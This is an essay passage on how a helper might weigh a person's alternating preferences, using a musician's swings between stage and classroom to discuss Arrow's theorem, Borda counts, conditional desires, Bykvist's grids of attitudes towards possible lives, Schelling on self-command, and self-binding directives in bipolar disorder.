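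- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No Dictator: there is no voter whose ranking always becomes the group's ranking.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

When there are at least three options, no method can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some follow William Riker in thinking that this result makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea, while others think it unreasonable to demand all of Arrow's conditions. Someone who agreed with Riker might say that "what Mara wants over her life as a whole" doesn't refer to anything once her phases disagree about three options. Someone who found the conditions too demanding would look for one to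 give up.

Following the wish of the moment violates No Dictator for as long as a phase lasts, because the current slice decides alone. Pettigrew objects that a dictatorship of the current self gives present values too much weight and can't balance them against future ones. In Mara's case, control passes to the opposite side every few months, which makes the rule less unfair but no better for planning.

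Pettigrew would rather give up Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. Vienneau (2015), in *Election Paradoxes And Faustian Agents*, also suggests looking beyond pairwise majorities when modelling a person with several selves, though he isn't sure how plausible the results would be. One alternative is the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 3 points to her first choice, 2 to her second and 1 to her last, and the option with the most points wins. For Mara's three equal phases, every life gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points. The Borda count therefore produces a tie instead of a circle, so a helper who needs a reason to move her does nothing.

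With unequal phases the Borda count can give an answer, but a third option that Mara would never choose can change it. Take the main case again, with four performing months and three teaching months, and add an office job. In performing months, she ranks the stage first, the classroom second and the office last. In teaching months, she ranks the classroom first, the office second and the stage last. The scores are:

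- classroom: (4 × 2) + (3 × 3) = 17
- stage: (4 × 3) + (3 × 1) = 15
- office: (4 × 1) + (3 × 2) = 10

Teaching now wins, although four months in seven still prefer the stage to the classroom, and the office is never her first choice.

Pettigrew would not necessarily count this against the method. If Mara ranks an office job between teaching and the stage, that is some evidence that she dislikes the stage a good deal during those months, which a simple majority vote leaves out. He admits the evidence is rough, since she might rank three lives in order while finding them almost equally good. If the helper knows how strong her wishes are, Pettigrew would use their strengths directly.

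Voters can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings. Pettigrew thinks this is no problem among the selves of one person, because the method uses their true preferences. But a helper has only Mara's answers. If Mara learned the method while on tour, she could pretend to prefer the office to the classroom. The stage would then win with 15 points, ahead of the office with 14 and the classroom with 13. So the Borda count recovers some information about strength of preference, but unlike the simple vote between two lives, it doesn't protect against exaggeration.

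### One agent or many voters

Even a voting rule without these defects might be the wrong kind of rule. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) argues that we have practical reasons to regard a person as one agent. She is replying to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who denied that any deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard allows that he may be right and looks for a person's unity in action instead. A person has only one body, so she has to resolve conflicts among her motives before she can act. If the two halves of her brain sent conflicting signals to her limbs, she could not act on either set.

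The other part of Korsgaard's argument is that a person deciding what to do thinks of herself as choosing among her desires for reasons. She may count a desire's strength as a reason to act on it, but that is different from waiting to see which desire moves her to act. By the same reasoning, Mara may take into account that in four months out of seven she wants to perform, but she still has to decide what to do.

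Korsgaard extends this unity over time by pointing out that most things people care about take time. When Mara wants to teach, she wants to prepare a class for its exams and see how the pupils do. A slice lasting a minute, or even a month, can't do that alone, so the wish involves her later selves. Korsgaard concludes that, when we view a person as an agent, we can give "no clear content" to the idea of a merely present self. If she is right, the voters' interests can't be separated in the way the voting model requires.

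Defenders of the model can reply with Korsgaard's own comparison between a person and a state. A nation, in her sense, is a group with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state by adopting a way, such as voting, to resolve conflicts, make decisions and plan for the future. On this reply, Mara's slices don't have to be separate agents before the vote. She becomes a unified agent partly by having a procedure and keeping to it. Pettigrew's version gives the current self the power to decide for the whole collective. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes that self as eventually stepping down and handing the power to the next.

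Some supporters of the model go further and treat the selves as separate. In *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, Jamison and Wegener propose that people think of their future selves as other people, and cite evidence that imagining one's own future and understanding other minds use similar brain systems. This is weak support for giving periods of a life a vote, because people might use similar brain systems to think about their future selves and their neighbours even if their future selves don't have the claims of separate people.

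The comparison with a state is the better reply, but it limits what a helper may do. In Korsgaard's account, the citizens adopt the procedure themselves. Mara would likewise have to accept the procedure in both phases, including which months vote and which options are on the ballot. A helper can't replace that acceptance by counting her months and announcing a result. In the main case, Mara has good reason while on tour to accept majority rule over full cycles, but much less reason while teaching, since she would be agreeing to lose every vote.

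## Wishes that hold only on a condition

When a rule counts Mara's wishes in each month as votes, each month's wish helps decide how she lives in all the others. But she may not have meant her wishes to apply so widely. If she wants in March to be on stage in December, she may want it only if she still feels like performing by then. To count only the wishes whose conditions hold, a helper first has to find out what conditions, if any, she attached to each one.

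### Cancelled wishes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) noticed that some desires are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still wants to swim then. If by then she would rather stay by the fire, nobody lets her down by leaving her there. Parfit thought it obvious that people can ignore such a desire once it is past.

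The swimmer's wish was not satisfied, because she didn't swim, but it seems wrong to call it frustrated. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley call such a wish cancelled. As *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) summarizes their view, a desire relates a person to two propositions, one stating what she wants and the other stating the condition under which the desire applies. If the condition is false, the desire is cancelled. For example, someone may want an ice cream later "if I still feel like it". Ordinary desires also have a condition, but it is trivially true.

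A persistence-conditional wish is a wish for something at a later time only if one still wants it then. It is easy to confuse with a wish for two things together. Suppose Mara wishes in March to be on stage in December and to be loving it. If she has lost her enthusiasm for the stage by December, that wish is frustrated, and a helper who could have sustained it had some reason to do so. If her wish was instead persistence-conditional, losing her enthusiasm cancels the wish, and the helper had no such reason.

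People seldom state the condition, but their reasons for a wish are evidence of it. Parfit pointed out that we want many things because we expect to be satisfied if we get them or distressed if we don't. Once the desire is gone, neither feeling would follow, so it is natural for such desires to be conditional on our still having them. If Mara wants a December tour because she enjoys touring, her wish is probably of this kind. The helper can also ask her whether she wants the tour to happen even if she later stops wanting it.

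Mara may never have considered whether her wish depends on her continuing to have it. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Liz Harman that a child's wish to be a fireman when he grows up is unconditional, and that the child assumes he will still want to be one. The paper replies that treating the wish as conditional explains why a grown man who has lost interest in fire engines is no worse off for working in a bank. On either view, the helper should raise the matter with Mara, because in March she assumes her wish will last, and by December it will have changed.

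### Ideals and other lasting claims

A person can want something for the future even if he will no longer want it then. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he becomes dishonest and lazy. He thinks ideals characteristically don't depend on the person continuing to hold them. A wish to marry can be conditional or unconditional. One person wants to marry only if he will like being married, while another wants to marry because he believes matrimony is sacred and has value whether or not anyone likes it.

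A wish can also be unconditional without being an ideal. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He then lost the wish without thinking any less of poetry. Mara's wishes may well be similar, since in May she can stop caring about performing without deciding that it is worthless. If so, her March wish to be on stage in December still holds in December, and the conditional rule gives the helper no reason to set it aside.

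Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying such a wish would do her any good. The talk *Past Desires and Well-being* names H. E. Baber as someone who thinks it would, and argues that desire theorists have to deny this. Parfit's example shows why they might want to. He imagines that for fifty years he pays into a fund to save Venice, because he wants above all for the city to survive and to help save it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. If past desires count as much as present ones, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, he may have to go on paying, although he no longer wants to and never will again. Mara's case is less clear, because the wish she loses in May comes back in August.

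### When the calendar drives the swings

Suppose Mara's reversals are time-driven and all her wishes are persistence-conditional. Her March wish about December lapses, because by December she wants to teach. Her June wish to be teaching in September lapses too. Only each phase's wish about its own months remains, so the conditional rule gives the same result as a rule that counts only now-for-now preferences. A helper who moves her at every swing satisfies all the remaining wishes and achieves the same 18 − 2c per cycle as before.

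The conditional rule has a better reason for leaving out the March wish, though, because Mara limited the wish herself. Hare needed a special requirement to exclude it. Bykvist restricts his matrix of attitudes across times to unconditional ones, so a lapsed wish would never appear in it.

For someone who alternates, the word "still" is ambiguous. In March, Mara wants to be on stage in September. She loses this wish in May and has it again from August. The condition is met if "still" means that she wants it when September comes, but it fails in May if "still" means that she wants it without a break. Her wish in September is enough to put her on stage then on either reading, but the difference matters in June, when a hall offers September dates and Mara insists that she has finished with touring. The helper can accept the dates based on her March wish only if a gap doesn't cancel it. A person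 who knows that she alternates would probably not want a gap to cancel her wish.

The rule also doesn't cover the cost of moving, c. It removes some wishes, and the helper then needs another rule to compare the rest with c. If the helper uses the sum rule and c = 8, Mara stays on stage through June, although her only remaining wish about June is to teach.

A more serious difficulty arises when a single choice covers both phases. Suppose an orchestra and a school each offer Mara a contract from January to July, and she can't leave early. She will want the orchestra for four of those months and the school for three. If a wish for a whole contract lapses unless she wants it throughout, both wishes lapse and the helper has nothing to act on. If the helper considers each month separately, both wishes survive in part and conflict over which contract to take. The helper must then weigh them, 12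 for the orchestra against 6 for the school, or count each month as one vote, 4 against 3. In the even case, a six-month contract would lead to a tie by either method. Having a child and emigrating are also hard to divide between phases, so the conditional rule is least useful for some of the largest decisions.

Conflicting ideals are a problem for the conditional rule even when every month can be arranged separately. Suppose that on tour Mara believes a gifted player owes it to music to perform, and that in the classroom she believes touring is vanity and her pupils should come first. She means each ideal to hold whatever she may later feel. Both therefore apply to every month, and the rule can't choose between them.

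Parfit thought that a rational person gives priority to the ideals she accepts now. In an example he took from Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit called it "clearly irrational" for the man to give these future values, which he now believes are worthless, the same weight as his present ones. For Mara, Parfit's view means following whichever ideal she holds at the time. That may be the best she can do from her own point of view, but a helper who has to plan for several phases will see her reject in June what she believed in April, and in August what she believed in June.

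Mara may have better judgement in one phase than in the other. Parfit considered whether people grow wiser or their ideals become corrupted, as when many poets make worse and worse selections of their own poems, and found neither more likely in general. Mara also can't consistently assume that she is always growing wiser. As Parfit pointed out, someone who believes this and can foresee a particular change of mind has in effect already changed her mind. In April, Mara can foresee adopting the teaching ideal in May and dropping it in August, so she would have to accept and reject it at once.

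She might instead doubt whatever she currently believes, because she has been just as certain of the opposite several times. Parfit took this kind of doubt seriously, but he argued that someone with no special reason to trust her present ideals should give weight to the ideals of everyone who is as likely to be right, not only to those she has held herself. If he is right, adding up Mara's ideals over time is the wrong approach. The helper would do better to discuss with her whether performing or teaching is more worthwhile, giving the views of other musicians and teachers as much weight as what she thought last spring.

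### The marriage dilemma

When a choice causes the reversal, a helper who follows conditional wishes may have nothing to act on. Bykvist's bachelor is considering marriage. If he marries, he will become a perfectionist about marriage, find his own lacking, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, he will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married. In the choice-driven version of Mara's case, she was content on stage for four months before she tired of it, but the bachelor always prefers the life he isn't leading. To compare the rules, suppose that he can marry and divorce as often as he likes and that a helper makes the arrangements.

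A helper who follows the man's current wish arranges a wedding, which makes the man want a divorce. The divorce then makes him want another wedding. If his preference changes as soon as he moves, he never spends a month in the life he wants, and he loses c with every move.

Under the conditional rule, the helper leaves the man's marital status as it is, because neither of his wishes meets its condition. While single, he wants to be married on the condition that he would still prefer it once married, and he wouldn't. While married, he wants to be single on a similar condition, which also fails.

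He always wants the life he isn't leading, so each month he is single counts as a vote for marriage and each month he is married counts as a vote for being single. A vote over his record therefore goes against whichever life he has led for longer. After ten years alone, the count is 120 to 0 for marriage. If he then marries, it takes another ten years for the count to become level. A month later the majority favors being single and he divorces, and from then on the majority changes every two months.

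Weighing his wishes by duration and strength gives the same result if the two wishes are equally strong. If he wants to leave a marriage three times as strongly as he wants to enter one, each married month offsets three single months, and in the long run he is married about a quarter of the time. He is no happier, because the totals only determine how he divides his time between two lives that he wants to leave.

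### Attitudes across possible lives

Bykvist analyses such dilemmas with a grid like his matrix of attitudes across times, except that the rows and columns stand for possible lives, only one of which the person will lead. Each row gives the attitudes he would have if he led a certain life, and each column gives the possible attitudes towards a certain life. Positive and negative numbers mean the same as before. The attitudes concern whole lives, which Bykvist assumes are equally long.

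He leaves the lives in his grids unnamed, but we can call them married and single. His Case 4 is then:

| | Towards married life | Towards single life |
|---|---|---|
| If married | 0 | −2 |
| If single | 8 | 6 |

This differs slightly from the dilemma, because the man would prefer marriage whichever life he led. Bykvist uses the case to show that two attractive principles conflict:

- Good if favoured when led: a life is good for a person if, and only if, he would favour it while leading it.
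- Better if preferred either way: if he would prefer one life to another whichever of the two he led, the preferred life is better for him.

The principle about favouring implies that married life is not good for him, because he would be neutral about it while married, and that single life is good for him, because he would favour it while single. A life that isn't good for him can't be better than one that is, so married life is not better. But he would prefer married life whether he married (by 0 to −2) or stayed single (by 8 to 6), so the principle about preference implies that married life is better, which contradicts the first conclusion.

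The contradiction depends only on his ranking within each row and on whether he would favour the life he leads, so there is no need to compare the strength of his attitudes across lives.

Bykvist gives up the principle about preference. He thinks comparisons alone leave out too much, and imagines someone who would rate two lives at −20 each if he led the first and at 20 each if he led the second. This person would be indifferent between the lives whichever he led, so a theory based only on comparisons implies that they are equally good, even though he would detest the first and love the second.

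The same principle can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose a man could be married, live with his partner unmarried, or live alone, and that his ranking would depend on which he did:

| Life he leads | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | Living alone | Married | Living together |
| Living together | Married | Living together | Living alone |
| Living alone | Living together | Living alone | Married |

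Whether married or living together, he would prefer marriage to living together, so marriage is better than living together. Whether living together or alone, he would prefer living together to living alone, so living together is better than living alone. But whether married or living alone, he would prefer living alone to marriage, so living alone is better than marriage. As in the voting cycle among Mara's three phases, each ranking is orderly in itself, but there is no best life for a helper to choose.

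A natural reply is to use the preferences the person actually has. By this standard, marriage is better for the bachelor while he is single, and single life is better for him once he marries. Bykvist objects that a life can't be better for someone if it would not be better for him if he led it. The standard also can't help the bachelor decide. To find out which option is right, he would first have to know which one he will take, and once he believes he knows what he will do, he has nothing left to deliberate about.

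He could look for a ratifiable option, one that he would prefer at least as much as the alternatives after choosing it. The philosopher who must choose between Oxford and Swedish folk music has two ratifiable options, since he would prefer whichever life he took up, but the bachelor has none.

Another repair is to judge all of a person's possible lives by his actual preferences. If he is single, his preferences as a single man would determine how good marriage would be for him, however much it changed him. Bykvist thinks this gives up the main attraction of a preference-based theory, which is that it adapts to the person. It also provides no way to compare the possible lives of a child whom a couple could have conceived but didn't.

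### The life he would favour more while leading it

Bykvist's solution is to compare how much the person would favour each life while leading it. His Case 3 represents the bachelor's dilemma:

| | Towards married life | Towards single life |
|---|---|---|
| If married | −2 | 0 |
| If single | 8 | 6 |

The comparison is between −2 for married life and 6 for single life. The 8 doesn't count, because it is his attitude to marriage while he is single. Single life is therefore better for him, and he should stay single even though he will go on preferring marriage. Bykvist (2010) concludes more generally, in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, that the better life need not be the one a person would rank first while living it.

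A helper who recorded only the bachelor's preferences could not reach this answer. In either life he prefers the other one by 2, so the monthly score used for Mara would give him −2 a month whether he was married or single. Treating his two possible selves as a group and adding up their attitudes also produces a tie, since married life gets −2 + 8 = 6 and single life gets 0 + 6 = 6.

Bykvist rejects such column totals, since he sees no reason why the attitudes of someone you would not become should affect the value of a life you would love. The totals can also change when a third life becomes available. In one of his examples, a person would rate one life at 0 and another at 20 whichever of them she led. If she led a third life, she would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5. The first column then totals 50 (0 + 0 + 50) and the second 45 (20 + 20 + 5), so the life she would be cold towards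 has a higher total than the one she would love.

The signs are enough to compare −2 with 6, because the man would dislike one life and like the other. If the numbers were 4 and 6, the helper would need a common scale to compare how much he would like his life as a perfectionist husband with how much he would like it as an easygoing single man. Bykvist thinks such comparisons make sense, just as we can say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, but he accepts that people disagree about how to explain them.

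The grid also shows why following the wish of the moment can leave the bachelor worse off, even if switching does no harm in itself. Bykvist's numbers are for whole lives, but suppose they apply month by month and the man's attitudes lag a month behind each change. In his first month of marriage he still has a single man's standards and rates marriage at 8. Then he becomes a perfectionist and asks for a divorce. In his first month alone he still has a husband's attitudes and rates single life at 0. Then his standards fall and he wants to marry again. The helper has put him in the life he prefers every month, but he averages only 4. He would have averaged 6 if he had stayed single and kept wishing he were married.

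The conditional rule can reach Bykvist's answer with a weaker condition, which requires only that the person would like the life he asked for once he was in it, not that he would still prefer it. The bachelor's wish to marry then lapses because he would rate marriage at −2, while his wish as a married man to be single stands because he would rate single life at 6. Bykvist describes a conditional attitude to marriage in terms of whether the person would still favour it. But the weaker condition decides between the two lives only when the person would like exactly one of them. If he rated the two lives at 4 and 6, both wishes would stand and the helper would again have to choose between them.

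None of this persuades a bachelor who wants to marry because he believes marriage is sacred. He wants to be married even if he would be miserable. Bykvist's answer concerns which life is better for the man himself, so a helper who is also supposed to serve his ideals needs another argument for keeping him single.

The helper can apply the solution to Mara by treating each arrangement (always touring, always teaching, or switching whenever her preference does) as a possible life. Bykvist's grid is built on the assumption that attitudes stay constant within a life, and Mara's do not. But he allows that outside this simplified model, a life can be good if the stretches a person favours make up for those she disfavours. This leads back to the sum rule for time-driven reversals, while for choice-driven ones the helper has to use the attitudes that each arrangement would produce.

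### Regret

The bachelor who stays single will wish he had married, and Bykvist's comparison seems to ignore this. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, agrees that a person should create the future self who will be better off, but suspects that Bykvist gives preferences between lives no weight against a person's attitude to the life he leads. The suspicion concerns a man who would prefer marriage whether or not he married, but who would hate his life if married and love it if single. Bykvist thinks it obvious that this man should stay single, but someone could agree and still think his preference for marriage counts for something.

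Bykvist considers a version that starts with how a person rates his own life and subtracts his regret, the amount by which he rates the best alternative higher. In the marriage dilemma the regret is 2 in both lives, so the scores become −4 for married life and 4 for single life, and the gap stays at 8 however heavily regret counts. Regret could matter in a closer case. If someone would rate his own life at 5 whichever of two lives he led, but would rate the first at 10 while leading the second, it seems reasonable to choose the first and avoid the regret.

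Bykvist's first objection is that subtracting regret makes the ranking of two lives depend on what else the person imagines. Suppose the person would rate one life at 0 and another at 20 whichever he led, but in the second he would also dream of a blissful third life, which he would rate at 100. The first life then scores 0 − 20 = −20 and the second 20 − 80 = −60. The first ranks higher, although he would prefer the second either way and perhaps nobody could give him the third.

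Bykvist also argues that the numbers in the grid already include regret. McKerlie describes someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. Bykvist agrees that this regret affects how well the person's life goes. But the grid records how the person feels about his life as a whole, including the career and the regret, so subtracting the regret would count it twice.

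This is a good reply if the helper knows what the person feels about the whole life. But a single man asked how he likes living alone may describe his quiet evenings and leave out the wife he wishes he had. The helper should also ask about regret, to correct the 6 before using it.

McKerlie also suggested that a frustrated preference might be bad in itself, even if it causes no regret. Bykvist replies that, on the simplest version of this idea, even someone leading the life he ranks first would be worse off in many respects, because he also prefers his second choice to his third and gets neither. Counting only the lives he ranks above his own avoids this result. Bykvist still doubts that missing a better life makes the present one worse if the person feels no regret, since "the absence of a good does not make a bad".

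If he is right about this, the months Mara spends in the life she wants less may not count as losses. If each of them adds 1 instead, permanent touring gives her 12 + 3 = 15 per cycle. Moving her at every time-driven swing is then better only if c is under 1.5, compared with under 6 on the original numbers.

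## Instructions given before a change of mind

Under the rules so far, the helper decides what to do based on the wishes Mara has at different times. Mara could instead try to settle the matter herself by telling the helper in one phase how to treat her in the next. A self-binding directive is an advance instruction to override one's own later refusal or request. The model is Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing and survive. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be let go.

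The economist Thomas Schelling treated this story as an example of a general problem. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) moves from Homer's lines to New Year's Day, when Schelling was sure that more people quit smoking than on any other day, although many relapse before the end of January. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) describes people who behave as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what happens while the other is in charge. To distinguish this from ordinary changes of mood, Schelling gave the example of a hotel guest who expects to want to watch the late film. Such a guest would normally make sure the room has a television, but one with a problem of self-command asks for a room without one and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

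Ulysses's crew have an easy decision because he wants to be free only while he can hear the song, and he agrees with his earlier order again once the ship has passed. While the song lasts, he also has no chance to give orders for the rest of the voyage. Mara, by contrast, spends months in each phase, and in both she can think ahead and write to her helper.

### Opposed instructions

Suppose that in March Mara tells the helper to keep her on stage for good, whatever she says later, and in June she gives the same instruction about the classroom. If one phase may bind the next, both instructions are valid, but the helper can't carry out both. Schelling looked at the same problem from the helper's side, asking whether we must, or even may, keep a promise to frustrate someone later if he then releases us from it.

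He doubted that the two selves could settle this between them, since they are never present together to negotiate. Instead, each tries to remove options the other would misuse, for example by keeping no liquor in the house. In a footnote he imagined each self hiring an attorney, so the attorneys could meet and agree on a bargain. Mara's helper might try to act for both selves in this way, but would still have to decide what each can fairly demand.

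American law mostly avoided the problem by not enforcing such vows. As Schelling explained, a guest can't give a weight-loss farm the legal power to hold him there once he asks to leave. A binding promise needs a second party, and someone who makes a promise to himself can release himself from it. Mara can avoid this difficulty by making her promise to someone else. An orchestra that signs her for a year has its own interest in holding her to the contract, as the army does in Schelling's example of a man who enlists to learn discipline.

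Binding also raises the question of whose autonomy the helper is protecting. Pettigrew notes that many philosophers think a person becomes less autonomous when someone removes an option she would have chosen. If each self has its own autonomy, Mara in March reduces the autonomy of Mara in June. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, Mara may still count as autonomous, because she has set a course for her life that she will largely endorse. This second view fits a gambler who asks the casino to turn him away once he has lost a certain amount, because he regrets the request only while he is at the table. It fits Mara less well, because she would object to her March instruction for three months in every seven.

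### Which instruction should count

The helper could obey whichever instruction came first. Schelling saw the danger that "the wrong self gets the jump" and uses the law to protect its power. For Mara, the result would depend on when the helper started work. An instruction from a performing phase keeps her on stage, for 6 per cycle, and one from a teaching phase keeps her in the classroom, for −6. The first instruction is also likely to be the least informed, since she may give it before she has tried the other life. New facts can also undermine it. Schelling imagined a man who arranges to pay a penalty if anyone catches him smoking, and then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Any exception made for him must not let a smoker with an ordinary craving avoid the penalty too.

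If the latest instruction counts instead, Mara's June letter cancels her March letter, and the helper again follows whatever she wants at the moment. An AI assistant told to refuse its user unhealthy food would have the same problem if the user could withdraw the instruction at dinner. To prevent this, the helper might accept only instructions that Mara gave before the current phase began. But the latest such instruction always comes from the opposite phase. The helper would obey the March letter in June and keep her on stage, then obey the June letter in August and keep her in the classroom. She would spend every month in the life she doesn't want at the time, for a total of −18 − 2c per cycle.

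A more promising test is whether Mara clearly remembered both phases when she gave the instruction. This excludes anything she wrote before her first spell in the classroom. But after one full cycle she can pass the test in either phase, so two opposed instructions may both pass. Remembering a phase is also different from being in it. Schelling discussed Captain Ahab, whose shipmates hold him down while the blacksmith cauterizes his leg. He had thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he noticed that he felt no fear when he said so, because nobody was about to burn him. He made the same point about people who can't get out of bed, writing "I write only when I am awake". On tour, Mara may remember exactly what she wanted in the classroom and still give it too little weight.

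The helper could also favour the phase with better judgement. Schelling listed conditions that lead us to discount what someone says, such as drowsiness, rage, infatuation and panic, but none of them describes Mara in either phase. He also reported the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which is absorbed in the present episode. This test favours the smoker who throws away his cigarettes, but it can't choose between Mara's phases, because in each she plans ahead and can work against the other. Asking her which set of preferences she would prefer to have is no better because, as Pettigrew points out, such higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones.

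The way a choice is described can affect which wish outsiders think shows better judgement. Schelling discussed patients who plead at night for their lives to end, express relief at midday that nobody took them seriously, and plead again the next night. When he presented this as a wish for life alternating with a wish for death, people sided with the wish for life. When he presented it as a settled preference for death combined with a horror of dying, it looked more like Ahab's case, in which the patient has to get through a brief ordeal. Mara's wish to teach could similarly be described as maturity or as stage fright. The helper may also have a stake in the choice. An agent who earns commission on concerts will readily believe that the touring Mara sees things more clearly.

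Schelling thought it might be a mistake to look for the authentic self, because both selves can be authentic. If both are, the helper has to divide something fairly between them, which is the problem the aggregation rules were meant to solve.

An instruction avoids the conflict if Mara confirms it in both phases. Schelling suggested that if people often made contracts in haste, the law could require them to ratify each contract three times, at set intervals. For Mara the length of the interval matters, because three signatures seven months apart would all come from the same phase, while three made two and a half months apart would always include both. She would probably confirm that the helper must never sell her instrument or withdraw her from a class just before its exams. She would not confirm an instruction to keep her on stage for good, unless moving had become so expensive that even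 her teaching self preferred to stop.

### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder already use instructions of this kind. Their episodes of mania or depression tend to recur, and during an episode they may refuse treatment they want when they are well. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person consents in advance to compulsory care.

While the person is well, she and her clinician write down which signs should trigger the directive and what should then happen. In an interview study, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle et al. (2023) describe one directive under which a woman is to be admitted and given a named medicine immediately if she develops manic symptoms or stops taking her medication. When the signs appear, a relative or clinician alerts the treating team, which seeks legal authorization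 to treat the person even if she refuses. Afterwards, she and the team can review how it went and revise the document. One service user in the study said that she learned more with each episode and could eventually list the medicines she did and didn't want.

The Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008. A new Compulsory Mental Health Care Act replaced the earlier provisions on 1 January 2020. *Zelfbindingsverklaring Wvggz*, a leaflet from the Dutch care provider GGZ Oost Brabant, says that the agreements bind even if the patient doesn't consent when the care is needed, and that they help her get the form of compulsory care she minds least. Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* says that compulsory care must normally be the only way to eliminate serious harm, proportionate to that harm, and effective. A judge can authorize it, or a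 mayor can order it in a crisis.

A directive can allow treatment to begin before harm becomes serious. One service user told van Melle et al. that clinicians could not have admitted her without one, because she never becomes dangerous enough.

The Act also protects what a patient wants at the time. Under Article 2:1, as printed in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, care providers must honour her wishes about compulsory care, with two exceptions. The first applies if she cannot reasonably assess her interests and her wish goes against them. The second applies if her life is in acute danger or there is a considerable risk of serious harm to others.

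Few people have used the Dutch provisions, and the procedure is slow. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment at once, yet the authorization did not come within the three days it was supposed to take. An episode can develop faster than that. Members of the research team have proposed that a psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply jointly, and that a judge then hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* concludes more generally that the Act's rules meant to enhance autonomy have also created more bureaucracy for patients.

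### What service users think of them

The largest study of service users' views is *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea to respect a person's advance care plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. The analysis covered 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder, of whom 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

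The researchers then analysed written reasons from 565 of these people, of whom 82% supported directives, 7% were ambivalent and 12% were opposed. The 77% is the better estimate of support, because people without a firm view were much less likely to explain their answer. Even that estimate is uncertain, because only 5.61% of those on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, a rate that includes carers, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

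Among supporters who gave reasons, 89% said that their thinking is distorted when they are unwell. Others hoped that a directive would get them treatment sooner or reduce the risk of suicide, and one said that it "gives back the power to me". Clinicians had detained 36% of the supporters at some point, compared with 25% of the opponents.

About half of the opponents had practical worries, for example that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. 40% said that their thinking when unwell is still valid, and 40% thought that directives could violate rights or show a lack of respect. One opponent described being happy and productive when manic and making changes that moved life forward. This person did most damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for an agreement that covered mania as well.

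Most respondents were presumably well when they filled in the survey, so it has the bias that Schelling noticed in himself. One supporter, looking back on being detained, said their views had been very different at the time. Support might be lower in a survey of people during manic episodes, although it would be hard to know how much their answers should count.

Later studies have been smaller. Between 2020 and 2021, van Melle et al. interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, including seven service users who had directives and 13 professionals. Participants mentioned greater autonomy, earlier treatment and better relationships with clinicians as benefits. Some thought a directive could prevent compulsory care, because a patient who is reminded of what she wanted may accept treatment voluntarily. They also described failures, including the case of a woman who had asked for medication immediately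 on admission, but whose ward did not learn of her directive for a week. The favourable view is unsurprising, since the researchers recruited people who had chosen to make directives or had helped to write them.

For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 service users, relatives and professionals in Germany and held a focus group with five researchers. The directives were not legally enforceable there, so participants judged them hypothetically. Their concerns included pressure on the person writing the directive and instructions that others might misinterpret.

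Schelling also found pressure the most persuasive objection to legally binding vows. If people can bind themselves, then employers, courts and spouses can demand that they do so. He cited a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman probation for welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilization.

*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments in 50 articles for and against directives. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* reports that the researchers want pilot schemes with capacity assessments, help with drafting directives, and independent review. Such pilots are needed because these studies recorded what people think and argue, and none measured whether people with a directive fare better than similar people without one.

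### Why lost capacity makes the case easier

Decision-making capacity is, roughly, the ability to understand and weigh the information relevant to a decision. Most respondents to Gergel and colleagues' survey seemed to assume that a directive should apply only once a person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. This condition resolves the conflict between opposed instructions. A manic patient might also want to forbid any future medication, for instance, but if she lacks capacity when she writes that instruction, it isn't valid, so only one of her two phases can issue directives.

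A lack of capacity also gives clinicians a reason, other than disagreement, to override the refusal. They can assess whether the patient understands what will happen without treatment, and an independent reviewer can check their assessment. The loss of capacity may be hard to identify in practice, but it is at least a fact that clinicians and relatives can look for. One Dutch service user, whose directive allows "a bit of excitement", said it was difficult to tell when normal excitement became mild mania.

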